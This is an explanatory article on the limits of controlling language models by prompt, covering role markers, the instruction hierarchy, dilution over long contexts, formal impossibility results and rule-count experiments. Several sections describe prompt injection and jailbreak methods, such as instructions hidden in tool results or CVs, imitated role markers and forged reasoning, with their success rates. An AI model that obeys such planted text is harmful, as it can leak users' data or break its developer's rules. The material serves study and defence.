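# Prompt engineering as a way to control language models: the limits set by context length and by adversarial prompts

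## How text in the context steers a language model

Prompt engineering is the practice of writing and arranging the text given to a language model so that it behaves as its developer wants. A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that build shop assistants, coding tools and search products on these programs mostly leave the model unchanged and place instructions, written in ordinary prose, ahead of the customer's text. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), a review of method in security research on language models, calls prompting "a new form of control" and compares it to a setting that an engineer tunes from outside. Prompting takes little effort and often works, but it has two limits. Instructions can lose influence or drop out as the surrounding text grows, and other people can add text to the same input that works against the instructions.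 Both limits come from the way a model processes its input.

### Tokens, context and attention

A model works on tokens, chunks of text about the size of a short word, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. For a sequence x₁, …, xₜ it computes the probability of every possible next token, P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). Software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again until the reply is complete. An instruction is part of the earlier tokens, so it can only act by shifting the probabilities of later ones. For example, a sentence forbidding large refunds makes some continuations less likely but doesn't rule any out.

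The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* includes the model's response in this total. The figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification for its flagship model, show the same, since a window of 1,050,000 tokens with up to 128,000 for output leaves 922,000 for input. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced a window of about the same size for those two models. The window is also the model's only memory. Models are stateless, as Evertz and colleagues note, so the software must resend everything relevant with each call, and anything over the limit is lost.

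Attention is the mechanism by which earlier tokens act on later ones. At the current position the model computes a query vector q; for each position j in view it computes a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The weight on position j is

aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d),

where d is the length of the vectors, and the result is the weighted sum Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ. A model repeats this many times over in each of many layers. The weights always add up to one, so the tokens of an instruction share a fixed budget with everything else in the context. That alone does not settle how weak an instruction becomes in a long text, since a close match between query and key can still draw most of the weight. Notice, too, that the formula has no term for who wrote token j.

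A language model learns to treat some text as commands through instruction training. Before that, it has been trained only to continue documents from a huge corpus. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that such a model, given an arithmetic problem, may write another problem instead of an answer. Early users got answers by labelling the speakers, as in a play script. Developers then trained models further on conversations in which the reply carries out the request in the preceding message, usually scoring the model only on the reply. This makes the model more likely to comply with text that resembles, in kind and position, the requests in those conversations.

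### A refund rule as the model receives it

An online shop that sells kitchen goods might run its customer service on a language model. The developer writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and is marked as the developer's. It describes the shop, lists the tools the model may call and includes the sentence "never promise a refund above $50". A customer writes that a $120 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop's software searches the help pages and pastes one about returns into the context. The model calls a tool that looks up the order, and the software adds the result, which contains the price, the delivery date and a free-text note from the courier.

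A chat template specifies how to convert all of this into one list of numbers. OpenAI describes one in its guide to the harmony format, which its open gpt-oss models use. Token 200006 opens a message and is followed by the name of a role, token 200008 ends this header and begins the content, and token 200007 closes the message. The format has five roles. "System" holds general settings such as the date, "developer" holds what most people call the system prompt, and the others are "user", "assistant" and "tool". The refund rule therefore goes in a developer message, the complaint in a user message, and the order record in a message labelled with the name of the tool that produced it.

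The returns page has no role of its own. If the software fetched it through a search tool, it appears as a tool result. If the developer's code attached it to the complaint, it appears under the customer's marker, and no special token separates the shop's words from the customer's. The sequence ends with an opening marker for the assistant, and the model continues from there. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* warns that without this marker, a model may continue the customer's message instead of answering it.

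OpenAI also ranks the roles by which should prevail in a conflict, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. This is a version of the instruction hierarchy, the rule that developer instructions outrank user instructions, which outrank text from tools and documents. Under this ranking, the $50 limit should override the customer's request and anything in the courier's note.

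### What the role markers enforce

The markers provide part of a security boundary, because only the template can insert the special tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a customer types out the characters of a marker, the tokenizer turns them into ordinary text. The true role of any passage can therefore always be recovered by going back to the nearest special token and reading the role name after it. A transformer (the standard architecture of language models) with just two layers could do that lookup. But no software forces the model to do it, and training determines how a marker affects the output.

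The markers that structure a chat differ between models, which suggests that they are a convention. Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library of open models, gives the example of two chat models built on the same base, Mistral-7B. One encloses the user's messages in markers, the other labels each speaker, and Hugging Face says either would perform drastically worse with the wrong tokens. Gemma-2-9B-it has no system role, so *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) had to test it without a system prompt. A textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), describes the markers as structural delimiters that a model learns to parse.

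Ye and colleagues tested how well four open models distinguish between roles, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that work on a model's internal activations. They trained the probes on identical web text under different role markers, so that only the marker could separate the classes. Then they put user messages from 200 real conversations under the tool marker. The probes still rated the text 76–88% user and never more than 20% tool, which shows that the text's style outweighed its marker. The models were mid-sized, at 20 to 120 billion parameters. Probes measure a model's representations rather than its behavior, but the ratings also predicted behavior. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) send out a private file, the success rate rose from 2% where the planted command registered least as user text to 70% where it registered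 most.

Edelman and colleagues attribute the weakness to training data in which style and marker nearly always agree. Short requests usually come from users and blocks of structured data from tools, so a model can guess the speaker from style, or from anything that resembles a boundary, and be right almost every time without learning to look up the real marker. The researchers reproduced this in a two-layer model trained on artificial conversations. After instruction training, the model identified the speaker by content. After further training against misleading content, its attention shifted to structure, but it still did not distinguish real markers from imitations.

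Commercial models show the two habits to different degrees. Gemini 3.6 Flash failed on imitation markers but hardly ever mistook the speaker because of content, while GPT-5.4 erred more often on content. In a simple tool-use test with everyday tasks, passages that combined both cues led every model tested to carry out the planted task more than 95% of the time, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so 72.5% of the time.

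Older technologies solved the equivalent problem by separating instructions from data. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recalls that people could operate a telephone switch by whistling into the phone until a 1980s standard moved control signals off the voice line. Parameterised queries similarly prevent a database from running a customer's input as an instruction. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may have no such solution, because they don't distinguish internally between data and instructions and only predict the next token.

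That seems right as a description of the architecture, but it understates what training adds. Role markers influence a model, though they cannot guarantee how it behaves. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) kept a passage byte-for-byte identical, changed only the role around it, and found that models became more likely to flag an error explicitly.

### Other places to put the rule

The shop's developer could keep the $50 limit in the prompt, train it into the model, or write it into the software around the model. The prompt is the quickest to change, because an edit takes effect at the next request. Training the limit into the model would mean fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the wanted behaviour. According to Anthropic's introduction to prompt engineering, fine-tuning takes hours or days, requires powerful hardware and a lot of labelled data, and leaves nothing a person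 can read afterwards.

A developer pays for the prompt on every call. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists an input price of $10 per million tokens, so a 2,000-token system prompt costs two cents per call, or $20,000 over a million calls. At the cached rate of $1 per million tokens, which applies to text the provider has recently processed, the total falls to about $2,000. OpenAI charges double rates for prompts above 272,000 input tokens. Anthropic says that prompts usually work across model versions without changes, but Evertz and colleagues say that small changes in wording can alter the output drastically and that different models favour different prompts. A developer who switches models should therefore test the prompt again.

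Training has a clear advantage because no amount of text can push a trained habit out of the context window. But its guarantee is still statistical and may cover less than the developer expects. Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist passages that imitate a user's content. It resisted new examples of that kind very well, but imitation markers still fooled it most of the time. Training on imitation markers gave no protection against imitated content.

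Only ordinary code can guarantee anything, and only what it can check. A payment service that rejects every refund above $50 will do so whatever the model writes, and David C recommends deterministic safeguards like this over attempts to keep hostile text away from the model. But the shop's rule concerns promises, which can be worded in many ways, so a filter that looks for dollar amounts would miss "we will refund you in full". The payment service would still block the refund, but a customer with a written assurance of $120 would have a grievance.

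### Three ways the rule can fail

Suppose the assistant does promise the customer $120. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) sorts the failures of such applications into fifteen types, including lost context, ignored constraints, conflicting instructions and prompt injection. For a single rule, there are three possibilities.

A model may fail to follow a rule because the rule is no longer in the context. The conversation may have outgrown the window, and Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* mentions that chat interfaces can drop the oldest text first. Or the software may have replaced earlier text with a shorter summary (compaction) that left the rule out. Vinay observes that no error message appears in such cases, and the system behaves as though the instruction had never existed. A developer can check for this failure by searching the exact input of the failed call for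 the rule.

If an instruction is in the context but the model doesn't follow it, the instruction may have had too little effect. One cause is dilution, the loss of an instruction's influence as other text is added to the context. Ye and colleagues found a possible mechanism using probes. The later a token came in the sequence, the less strongly the probes identified it as system text, and inserting system markers made no difference. This would weaken a rule near the end of a very long system prompt, but it explains less well why a rule in the opening lines fades as a conversation goes on.

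A model may also break a rule because another instruction outweighed it. That instruction can come from a harmless source. For example, the shop's own returns page may offer full refunds within 30 days, which gives the model two statements of policy from the same company. One can test for this by deleting the competing instruction and running the call again several times. If the model still breaks the rule, the rule was weak to begin with. The two causes can overlap, since a long and insistent complaint both dilutes the rule and competes with it, but the remedies differ. Repeating the rule may help against dilution, whereas a contradiction on the returns page has to be corrected on the page itself.

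### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Competing instructions that someone plants on purpose are classified by who writes them and whose rule they break. In direct prompt injection, the user writes input meant to override the developer's instructions, as when a customer composes a message to get past the $50 limit. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model will process, such as a web page or an email. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre makes the same distinction in its public guidance. In the shop's system, the courier's note could carry such instructions. Its author never talks to the assistant, and the person harmed may be the customer, for instance if the planted text gets the assistant to send her address elsewhere. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction to approve the application in a CV that a recruiter's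 model will score.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. The user usually writes it, as in direct injection, but it breaks a rule set by the company that made the model. A customer who gets instructions for a weapon from the shop's assistant has jailbroken it, even if the shop's developer never mentioned weapons. Getting a $120 promise is not a jailbreak, because safety training doesn't cover kettle prices.

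Some attacks can reasonably be called either jailbreaks or prompt injections, so figures for the two from different papers may cover some of the same attacks. Ye and colleagues put forged reasoning, which imitated the target model's own, into user messages that contained harmful requests. On a benchmark of 313 such requests, the forgeries succeeded more than 80% of the time on three models and 17–52% of the time on the GPT-5 series, compared with 0–4% for the plain prompts and standard jailbreaks. The attack is a jailbreak because it gets the model to comply with harmful requests. Ye and colleagues also class it as prompt injection because it passes off a user's text as text with higher authority.

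### Compliance rate and attack success rate

Compliance rate is the share of responses that obey the instruction being tested, so it depends on which responses are counted. If the shop reviews 1,000 conversations and finds 30 promises above $50, compliance is 97%. But if only 100 of those customers asked for more than $50, and all 30 failures were among them, compliance for that group is 70%.

Attack success rate can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of targets (such as a particular model or forbidden task) on which an attack works at least once within a stated number of attempts. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time, independently on each try, has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of succeeding at least once in eight tries. But the average can also be 10% because the attack always works on one target in ten and never on the others, in which case eight tries succeed on no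 more targets than one try does. Converting one rate into the other therefore requires knowing how the successes are spread across targets. Real attackers can retry, so a low rate per attempt is weak evidence that a model is safe. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human testers routinely reached a 100% success rate against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

The success rate of planted instructions should also be compared with how often the model follows the same instructions from the user. In one family of office tasks, Edelman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of malicious instructions planted in tool results and 28.6% of the same instructions when the user gave them openly. The test favored the attacker, who could insert any characters unfiltered, but under those conditions the model's refusals did not depend on where the instruction came from.

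## Formal results on the reach of a prompt

A theorem can cover every possible prompt, whereas compliance rates and attack success rates describe only prompts that someone has tried. But a theorem holds only for models that meet its assumptions. Formal results on prompting range from modest proofs about a single attention layer to claims that no training can prevent jailbreaks. The algebra in most of these results is sound, but their assumptions are open to doubt.

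### What a short prompt can force

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, treated prompting as a problem in control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs can steer a machine. They start from a fixed text x₀ and put a control prompt u of at most k tokens in front of it. An output y is reachable from x₀ if some such u makes the model produce y, assuming the model always picks the most probable next token.

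"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" tests how often adding a short prompt to a Wikipedia passage of 8 to 32 tokens can force a chosen next token from Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. Prompts of ten tokens or fewer forced the token that actually came next in over 97% of 5,000 cases, and forced targets among the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely over 85% of the time. For targets drawn uniformly from the whole ranking, the success rate on Falcon-7b fell to 46%, though some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with prompts of four tokens or fewer.

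These percentages are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. They also concern one output token at a time, from small models that are now old. More importantly, the search tailored each prompt to one passage. An attacker can similarly try many prompts against a fixed system prompt, but the shop's developer has to write the refund rule before knowing what any customer will say. Reachability therefore describes the attacker's position better than the developer's, although the experiments put the control text before the fixed text and an attacker's text usually comes after it.

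Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit for a single attention layer. The control tokens must cancel the component of the layer's output at position i that is at right angles to the desired output when only the fixed text is present. Each control token can contribute at most γᵢ, so k control tokens cannot produce the desired output if this component is larger than kγᵢ. Even if the component is no larger than kγᵢ, the output may still be unreachable. The limit per token is γᵢ = C/gᵢ, where C depends on the layer's weights and the size of the token vectors, and gᵢ is the sum of exp(score) over the fixed text. A longer fixed text makes gᵢ larger, which reduces the amount each control token can contribute. The theorem covers one layer and an exact output vector, whereas in a whole model many different vectors lead to the same next token.

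### One prompt for every input

A system prompt has to produce the right responses to many different inputs, and there are far more ways to assign responses to inputs than there are prompts. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) counts both for the smallest case, where the developer controls one token, the user supplies one and the model answers with one. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^V ways to assign an answer to every input but only V prompts. A prompt of n tokens gives V^n choices, so with Llama's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the prompt would need about 32,000 tokens for there to be as many prompts as assignments.

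Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar limit for longer texts in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. A hard prompt consists of ordinary tokens, whereas a soft prompt consists of vectors that an optimiser can set to any value. They fix a model and look for one hard prompt that gets it to answer every query in a finite set correctly, with the prompt's length bounded by a polynomial in the length of the answers. For some sets of queries, every model has at least one set of answers that no such prompt can make it give. This limit matters less in practice than it may seem to, because nearly all possible sets of answers are arbitrary and have no practical use, and the proof doesn't rule out any particular useful instruction.

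Finding a good prompt can also be hard. Yu and colleagues show that deciding whether an adequate prompt exists is NP-complete, even for a single query and answer, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Their proof encodes a standard logic problem in a specially constructed transformer, so it concerns the worst case. On real models, the searches by Bhargava and colleagues usually found a working prompt of ten tokens or fewer, so this kind of hardness is not a reliable defense against attackers.

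Their result on testing is more useful in practice. If a developer tunes a prompt on a set of examples, the prompt will perform similarly on new examples from the same source only if the set is large enough, and the required size grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. For a 2,000-token system prompt, that suggests thousands of examples rather than dozens, though the constants in the bound are unknown. The bound also assumes that future inputs resemble the test inputs, and an attacker's inputs will not.

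### What a prompt leaves unchanged inside attention

Even a well-chosen prompt can act on a fixed model only in certain ways. Let λ be the share of attention that a later position gives to the prompt, and let aⱼ be the weight it would give to token j of the other text if the prompt were absent. With the prompt in place, the weight becomes

a′ⱼ = (1 − λ)aⱼ.

The prompt adds terms to the denominator of the softmax without changing the existing numerators, so every other weight shrinks by the same factor. A word of the customer's complaint that had twice the weight of another still does. The layer's output moves from t, its value without the prompt, to (1 − λ)t + λp, where λ is the prompt's share of the attention weight and p is the weighted average of the prompt's value vectors. As Petrov and colleagues put it, a prompt can only bias the layer's output, while fine-tuning can change what the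 layer attends to.

Experiments on small transformers tested the consequences. A single-layer model had learned to sort ten digits in ascending order. Ordinary fine-tuning retrained it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. Prefix-tuning, which puts optimised vectors in front of the input at every layer and can do anything a text prompt can, scored 0%. But when a model had been trained on four tasks in equal proportion (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two), a prefix could select any of them with at least 90% accuracy. In a 40-layer model, a prefix combined two learned skills, sorting and adding one, with 93% accuracy, but reached only 1% on counting how often each digit occurred.

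On this account, prompts select and combine the model's existing abilities. A prompt should therefore be able to make a model enforce a refund limit, which only requires comparing two amounts and declining politely. Jailbreaks also fit this account, and Petrov and colleagues infer from the success of adversarial prompts that safety training masks undesirable skills without removing them.

The constant ratios hold exactly only within one layer. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) restates the theorem with this restriction, because a prefix at a lower layer changes the queries, keys and values in higher layers. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports experiments in which prefixes significantly altered the attention patterns of language models, and longer prefixes altered them more, yet the prefixes still performed badly. This casts doubt on fixed attention patterns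 as the reason for the poor performance, though it doesn't contradict the theorem. Petrov and colleagues add that their results may not apply to prompts placed after the other text, where a reminder or an attacker's message would usually go.

### The dilution argument

The factor λ is also where context length enters. Rivasseau (2025), in *Invasive Context Engineering to Control Large Language Models*, argues from length alone that system prompts lose their hold. A system prompt of s tokens has a share s/l of a context of l tokens. Since s is fixed and l grows, the share tends to 0, and Rivasseau concludes that attention to the system prompt, and its influence on the output, decline too. The proposed remedy is to insert a reminder of r tokens after every t tokens of context. The total share is then

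s/l + r/t,

which stays above r/t however long the context becomes.

Rivasseau reports no experiment. The arithmetic of token shares is correct, but attention is not proportional to token count. Suppose n rule tokens score δ higher than all the others, where the score is the quantity q·k/√d inside the softmax. Their share of attention is

n·exp(δ) / (n·exp(δ) + l − n).

When 500 rule tokens are in a context of 100,000 tokens and scores are equal (δ = 0), the rule tokens receive 0.5% of the attention, as Rivasseau's ratio implies. An advantage of about 3.1 raises their share to 10%. An advantage of 8 raises it to 94%, or to 60% in a context of a million tokens. The advantage needed for a given share grows only logarithmically with context length, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase.

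The table compares this with a context in which the developer repeats a 50-token reminder every 2,000 tokens.

| Context length | Share at equal scores, rule only | Advantage needed for 10% | Share at equal scores, with reminders | Advantage needed for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 0.7 | 7.5% | 0.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 3.1 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 5.4 | 2.55% | 1.4 |

The reminder formula does capture a real benefit. As the context grows, a rule without reminders needs an ever larger advantage over the surrounding text, but with reminders the necessary advantage levels off at about 1.5. Rivasseau also claims that the operator can ensure a minimum share of attention. That would require the reminder to score at least as high as the text around it, and an attacker who writes that text has an incentive to make it score high. If every other token scored 3 higher, reminders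 that made up 2.5% of the tokens would get 0.13% of the attention.

A rule can influence the output even when it receives a small share of attention. In the expression (1 − λ)t + λp, this can happen when λ is small but later layers are sensitive to the direction of p. A rule can also act through other text. If the assistant has already told the customer that refunds stop at $50, that reply repeats the rule in a more recent position.

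The only practical evidence in the paper is Anthropic's trial of reminders in long conversations with its Claude models in September and October 2025. Some users complained that the reminders abruptly returned the chatbot to its standard personality, and Rivasseau takes this as a sign that the reminders worked. The complaints suggest a noticeable effect but do not show how large it was, and they came from users who were seeking companionship rather than trying to defeat a safeguard.

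However, Rivasseau acknowledges that reminders take up context and can distract the model from its task. Yu and colleagues prove an extreme version of this. When a prompt is much longer than the task, the model will, with high probability, give the same answer, taken from the prompt itself, to every query of the same length that ends in the same token. They recommend keeping a prompt's length in proportion to that of the answers.

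### Does safety training need exponentially more data?

Rivasseau argues that reminders are necessary partly because the number of training examples needed to cover every possible abuse in a context of length l grows at least as fast as kˡ, for some constant k greater than 1. The number of possible texts does grow that fast, but the number of examples needed would have to grow as fast only if the model learned nothing from one text about another.

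A standard result from learning theory shows that a learner can need far fewer examples than there are possible inputs. If it has to choose among H candidate rules, one of which is correct, then (ln H + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough to get the error rate below ε with probability 1 − δ. With a million candidates and both ε and δ set to 1%, that is about 1,842 examples, whether each has a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand. A language model chooses among far more than a million possibilities, but its number of parameters doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the text. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) derives a bound for training language models in which the number of distinct prompts has to be large compared with the number of parameters, and no term grows exponentially with length.

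A better version of the claim concerns inputs chosen by an attacker. Bounds of this kind limit the average error on inputs like those in training, but an attacker will look for the remaining 1% and use it repeatedly. A guarantee for every input might require training examples that cover nearly all possible inputs. However, nobody has such a guarantee for short contexts either, so the lack of one doesn't distinguish long contexts from short ones. Edelman and colleagues got only narrow protection from training on one kind of imitation, which suggests that the variety of the examples matters at least as much as their number.

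### The mixture argument

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, claim that for any behavior a model has some probability of showing, there are prompts that bring it out. They describe the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ behaves badly in some respect, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. One can picture the two as different writers, with the model unsure which of them is producing the text. Safety training makes α small, but in this framework it doesn't make it zero.

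Each sentence of a prompt is then evidence about the writer. By Bayes' rule, after sentences s₁, …, sₙ the log odds of the bad component are

log(α/(1 − α)) + Σᵢ log[P₋(sᵢ | earlier text) / P₊(sᵢ | earlier text)].

An attacker can write sentences typical of P₋. If the two components remain distinguishable, each sentence adds at least some amount β on average, so the sum eventually outweighs any starting value. From then on, the model's predictions are close to those of P₋.

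A short adversarial prompt may be enough to elicit bad behavior. Suppose the prior odds of the bad component are one in a million and each adversarial sentence adds 2 nats (natural-log units) of evidence, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. The attacker must overcome ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats, so about seven sentences bring the odds to even and ten bring the bad component's weight to over 99%. A system prompt that contributes 10 nats in favor of good behavior raises the total to 23.8 nats, so the attacker needs twelve sentences instead of seven to reach even odds. Making the bad behavior a thousand times rarer would add only three or four sentences.

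Several defences make an attack longer but not impossible, and the theorems give the length needed against each. Against a system prompt, the attacker needs extra text roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the attacker must also outweigh the model's own refusals, which count as evidence for P₊. If the developer samples n replies and keeps the best-behaved one, the attacker needs only (ln n)/β more sentences, or about four for a thousand replies when β is 2 nats per sentence.

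Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat. They couldn't extract a bad component from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used that in place of P₋. Prompts sampled from the copy made the original model disagreeable after about three sentences, as a fitted curve predicted, and a system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. They estimated β at 20 nats per sentence, ten times the value in the example above and five times the value for the model before safety training. They therefore conjecture that safety training makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behavior, in which case each adversarial sentence would have a larger effect. The evidence is thin because they tested only two behaviors on one family of models.

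The mixture argument and the dilution argument have different implications for harmless text. Under dilution, 100,000 tokens of delivery records weaken the refund rule by their presence alone. Under the mixture argument, they don't change the odds that the assistant will follow the rule, because the records are equally likely whether it does or not. Only text that makes a breach more probable weakens the rule, and a few sentences of such text can weaken it more than a long archive of harmless records.

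### Objections to the mixture

Any distribution can be split into two parts, so the formula for P requires almost no assumptions. The theorem's main assumptions are about P₋, which must keep behaving badly on average after any prompt and must stay distinguishable from P₊ however long the text becomes, though an appendix allows the difference to shrink slowly. A softmax gives every token some probability, so a model has a nonzero chance of producing almost any sentence, but this does not show that it contains a component that keeps behaving badly after every prompt.

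If training taught a model to return to good behavior after any run of bad sentences, the model couldn't contain a persistent bad component, because the theorem shows that a model with such a component converges to it on exactly those texts. Assuming that a model contains one is therefore close to assuming the conclusion. Whether real models satisfy this assumption is an empirical question, and a demonstration with disagreeableness in Llama 2 can't answer it for dangerous requests to much more heavily trained models.

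The derivation also assumes that the prompt and the reply come from the same hidden writer. In a chat, however, an abusive message from a customer is evidence about the customer. A model that distinguished the speakers could process any amount of abuse without treating it as a sign of how the assistant behaves, so each sentence would contribute close to 0 nats of evidence about the assistant. Ye and colleagues found with their probes that current models don't distinguish speakers reliably, so this objection weakens the argument but doesn't refute it.

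*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) also supports the Bayesian part. It explains how networks trained across many tasks come to act as Bayesian predictors over their training distribution, and it treats the optimal prompt as the evidence that best conditions such a predictor. Small experiments on transformers and an older type of network illustrate this. The theory also implies that no prompt can achieve some target tasks, which instead require changes to the network's weights. This agrees with the sorting experiments. It also shows the limit of the mixture argument, since evidence can increase a component's weight in the mixture but can't create a new component.

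### A geometric argument that jailbreaks are unavoidable

Su and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming a mixture of writers. They model whole answers, whereas Wolf and colleagues score single sentences. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a forbidden subject, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change the query but not the concept. For a given concept, they represent each distribution the model could have over the possible answers as a point in a space. The harmful region of this space contains the distributions that give harmful answers a total probability of at least p. Safety training moves the model into the safe region, and the attacker tries to push it back by rewording the query.

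Two assumptions do most of the work. Training never eliminates the harmful answers, so they remain possible at low probability, and an attacker can move the model's distribution by up to a distance ε towards the harmful region. The probability that a jailbreak exists is then at least

1 − γₛ(1 − Φ(a)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and a increases with ε and with the number of harmful answers relative to safe ones. The factor γₛ measures how densely training has packed models into the part of the safe region that the attacker can't reach, compared with an even spread over the whole space.

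The strength of the guarantee depends on that factor, γₛ. If 1 − Φ(a) is 0.03 and γₛ is 1, a jailbreak exists with a probability of at least 97%. If γₛ is 10, the guarantee drops to 70%, and at 50 the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing. Safety training is meant to concentrate models in the safest region, which raises γₛ, so the theorem, titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable", gives its weakest guarantee where training has worked best. The comparison with an even spread also takes into account how many different harmful answers there are, whereas users are affected by how likely those answers are.

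The two impossibility arguments are mathematically independent, but both assume that harmful behavior survives training at low probability. Su and colleagues support this assumption with earlier work that extracted harmful answers from safety-trained models just by changing how tokens are sampled. Their definition of a jailbreak also favors the attacker, since with p at 1% a prompt counts even if it takes around a hundred attempts to get one harmful answer. Rivasseau cites their theorem as a reason to doubt that anyone can secure long conversations, but Su and colleagues say their framework may not capture multi-turn conversations.

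Su and colleagues also used the analysis to improve training. Standard methods penalise a model for departing from a reference copy, which preserves the copy's harmful answers. For harmful requests, they changed the reference by adding a sentence about ethical standards before the request. Averaged over eleven kinds of test, most of them jailbreak methods, the attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one benchmark and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another.

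## Experiments on rule count and context length

Theorems establish limits on what a prompt can do, but experiments are needed to measure how often a model follows its instructions when nobody is trying to defeat them. Researchers have compared prompts with other ways of steering a model, and have added rules, conversation, documents or steps until compliance fell. Prompts do very well when the context contains one short instruction and little else.

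### Prompting compared with other steering methods

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared twelve methods of making a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated requests. They used 500 concepts and two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the researchers put it before the request. Fine-tuning used 72 example responses per concept. Most of the other methods change the model's internal activations while it writes. One uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many separate features, so that an operator can strengthen the feature for a concept.

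A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, its relevance to the request and its fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them gives zero overall. Prompting averaged 0.89, the best kind of fine-tuning 0.74 and sparse autoencoders 0.17. Prompting and the best fine-tuning scored about the same on the 2B model, but prompting led by 1.07 to 0.77 on the 9B model. More capable models may therefore be easier to steer by prompt, although this evidence is limited to two model sizes from one family.

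Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the low score for sparse autoencoders. They selected and labelled the features with a supervised procedure and got results close to those of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. But LoRA scored only 0.62 in the original comparison, so prompting is still ahead.

These conditions favored prompting because each test had one instruction, one request and an answer of at most 128 tokens. A system prompt usually contains many instructions and has to remain effective throughout a conversation.

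### How many rules a model can keep at once

If a model follows each of 50 rules in 99% of its responses, and the failures are independent, it follows all 50 in 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60.5% of responses. If the failures are not independent, that share can range from 50%, when no two failures fall in the same response, to 99%, when the failures for every rule fall in the same responses.

Rules also differ in difficulty. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, one rule at a time. It always followed a ban on commas, but it met a required sentence count only 73% of the time and two kinds of character count 81% and 62% of the time. If failures on those three rules are independent, the model would follow all three in 37% of responses, so three hard rules can reduce compliance more than fifty easy ones.

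In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested much longer lists with VeyraBench, a benchmark that has not been peer reviewed. Five models were given 10 to 160 rules for writing a short essay, and code checked every rule. Five rules stayed the same: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. All the others required or banned particular words. Each figure in the table is the share of 160 responses that followed every rule.

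| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

Eliav describes this as a collapse to zero by 80 rules. That is very nearly right, but with 80 rules Gemini Flash still wrote three perfect responses and Qwen 27B wrote one.

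For most of the models, the combined effect of a small risk of failure on each rule explains only part of the decline. At ten rules, 93.8% of Sonnet's responses were perfect, which corresponds to about 99.4% compliance per rule. At that rate, 77% of responses would be perfect at 40 rules and 60% at 80, but the actual figures were 23.8% and zero. Only Qwen 27B stayed close to the prediction, with 35% expected and observed at 20 rules, and 12% expected and 9% observed at 40.

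The rules therefore seem to interfere with one another. Eliav reports that compliance falls to the same minimum when only the five fixed rules are scored. Those five don't change as the list grows, so the added word rules must make them harder to follow. For instance, a length limit may be harder to meet in an essay that must also include dozens of prescribed words.

Counting only perfect responses is strict, since a response that follows 79 of 80 rules is scored as a failure. The shop's developer cares much more about the $50 refund limit than about exclamation marks, and would learn more from a separate compliance rate for that limit.

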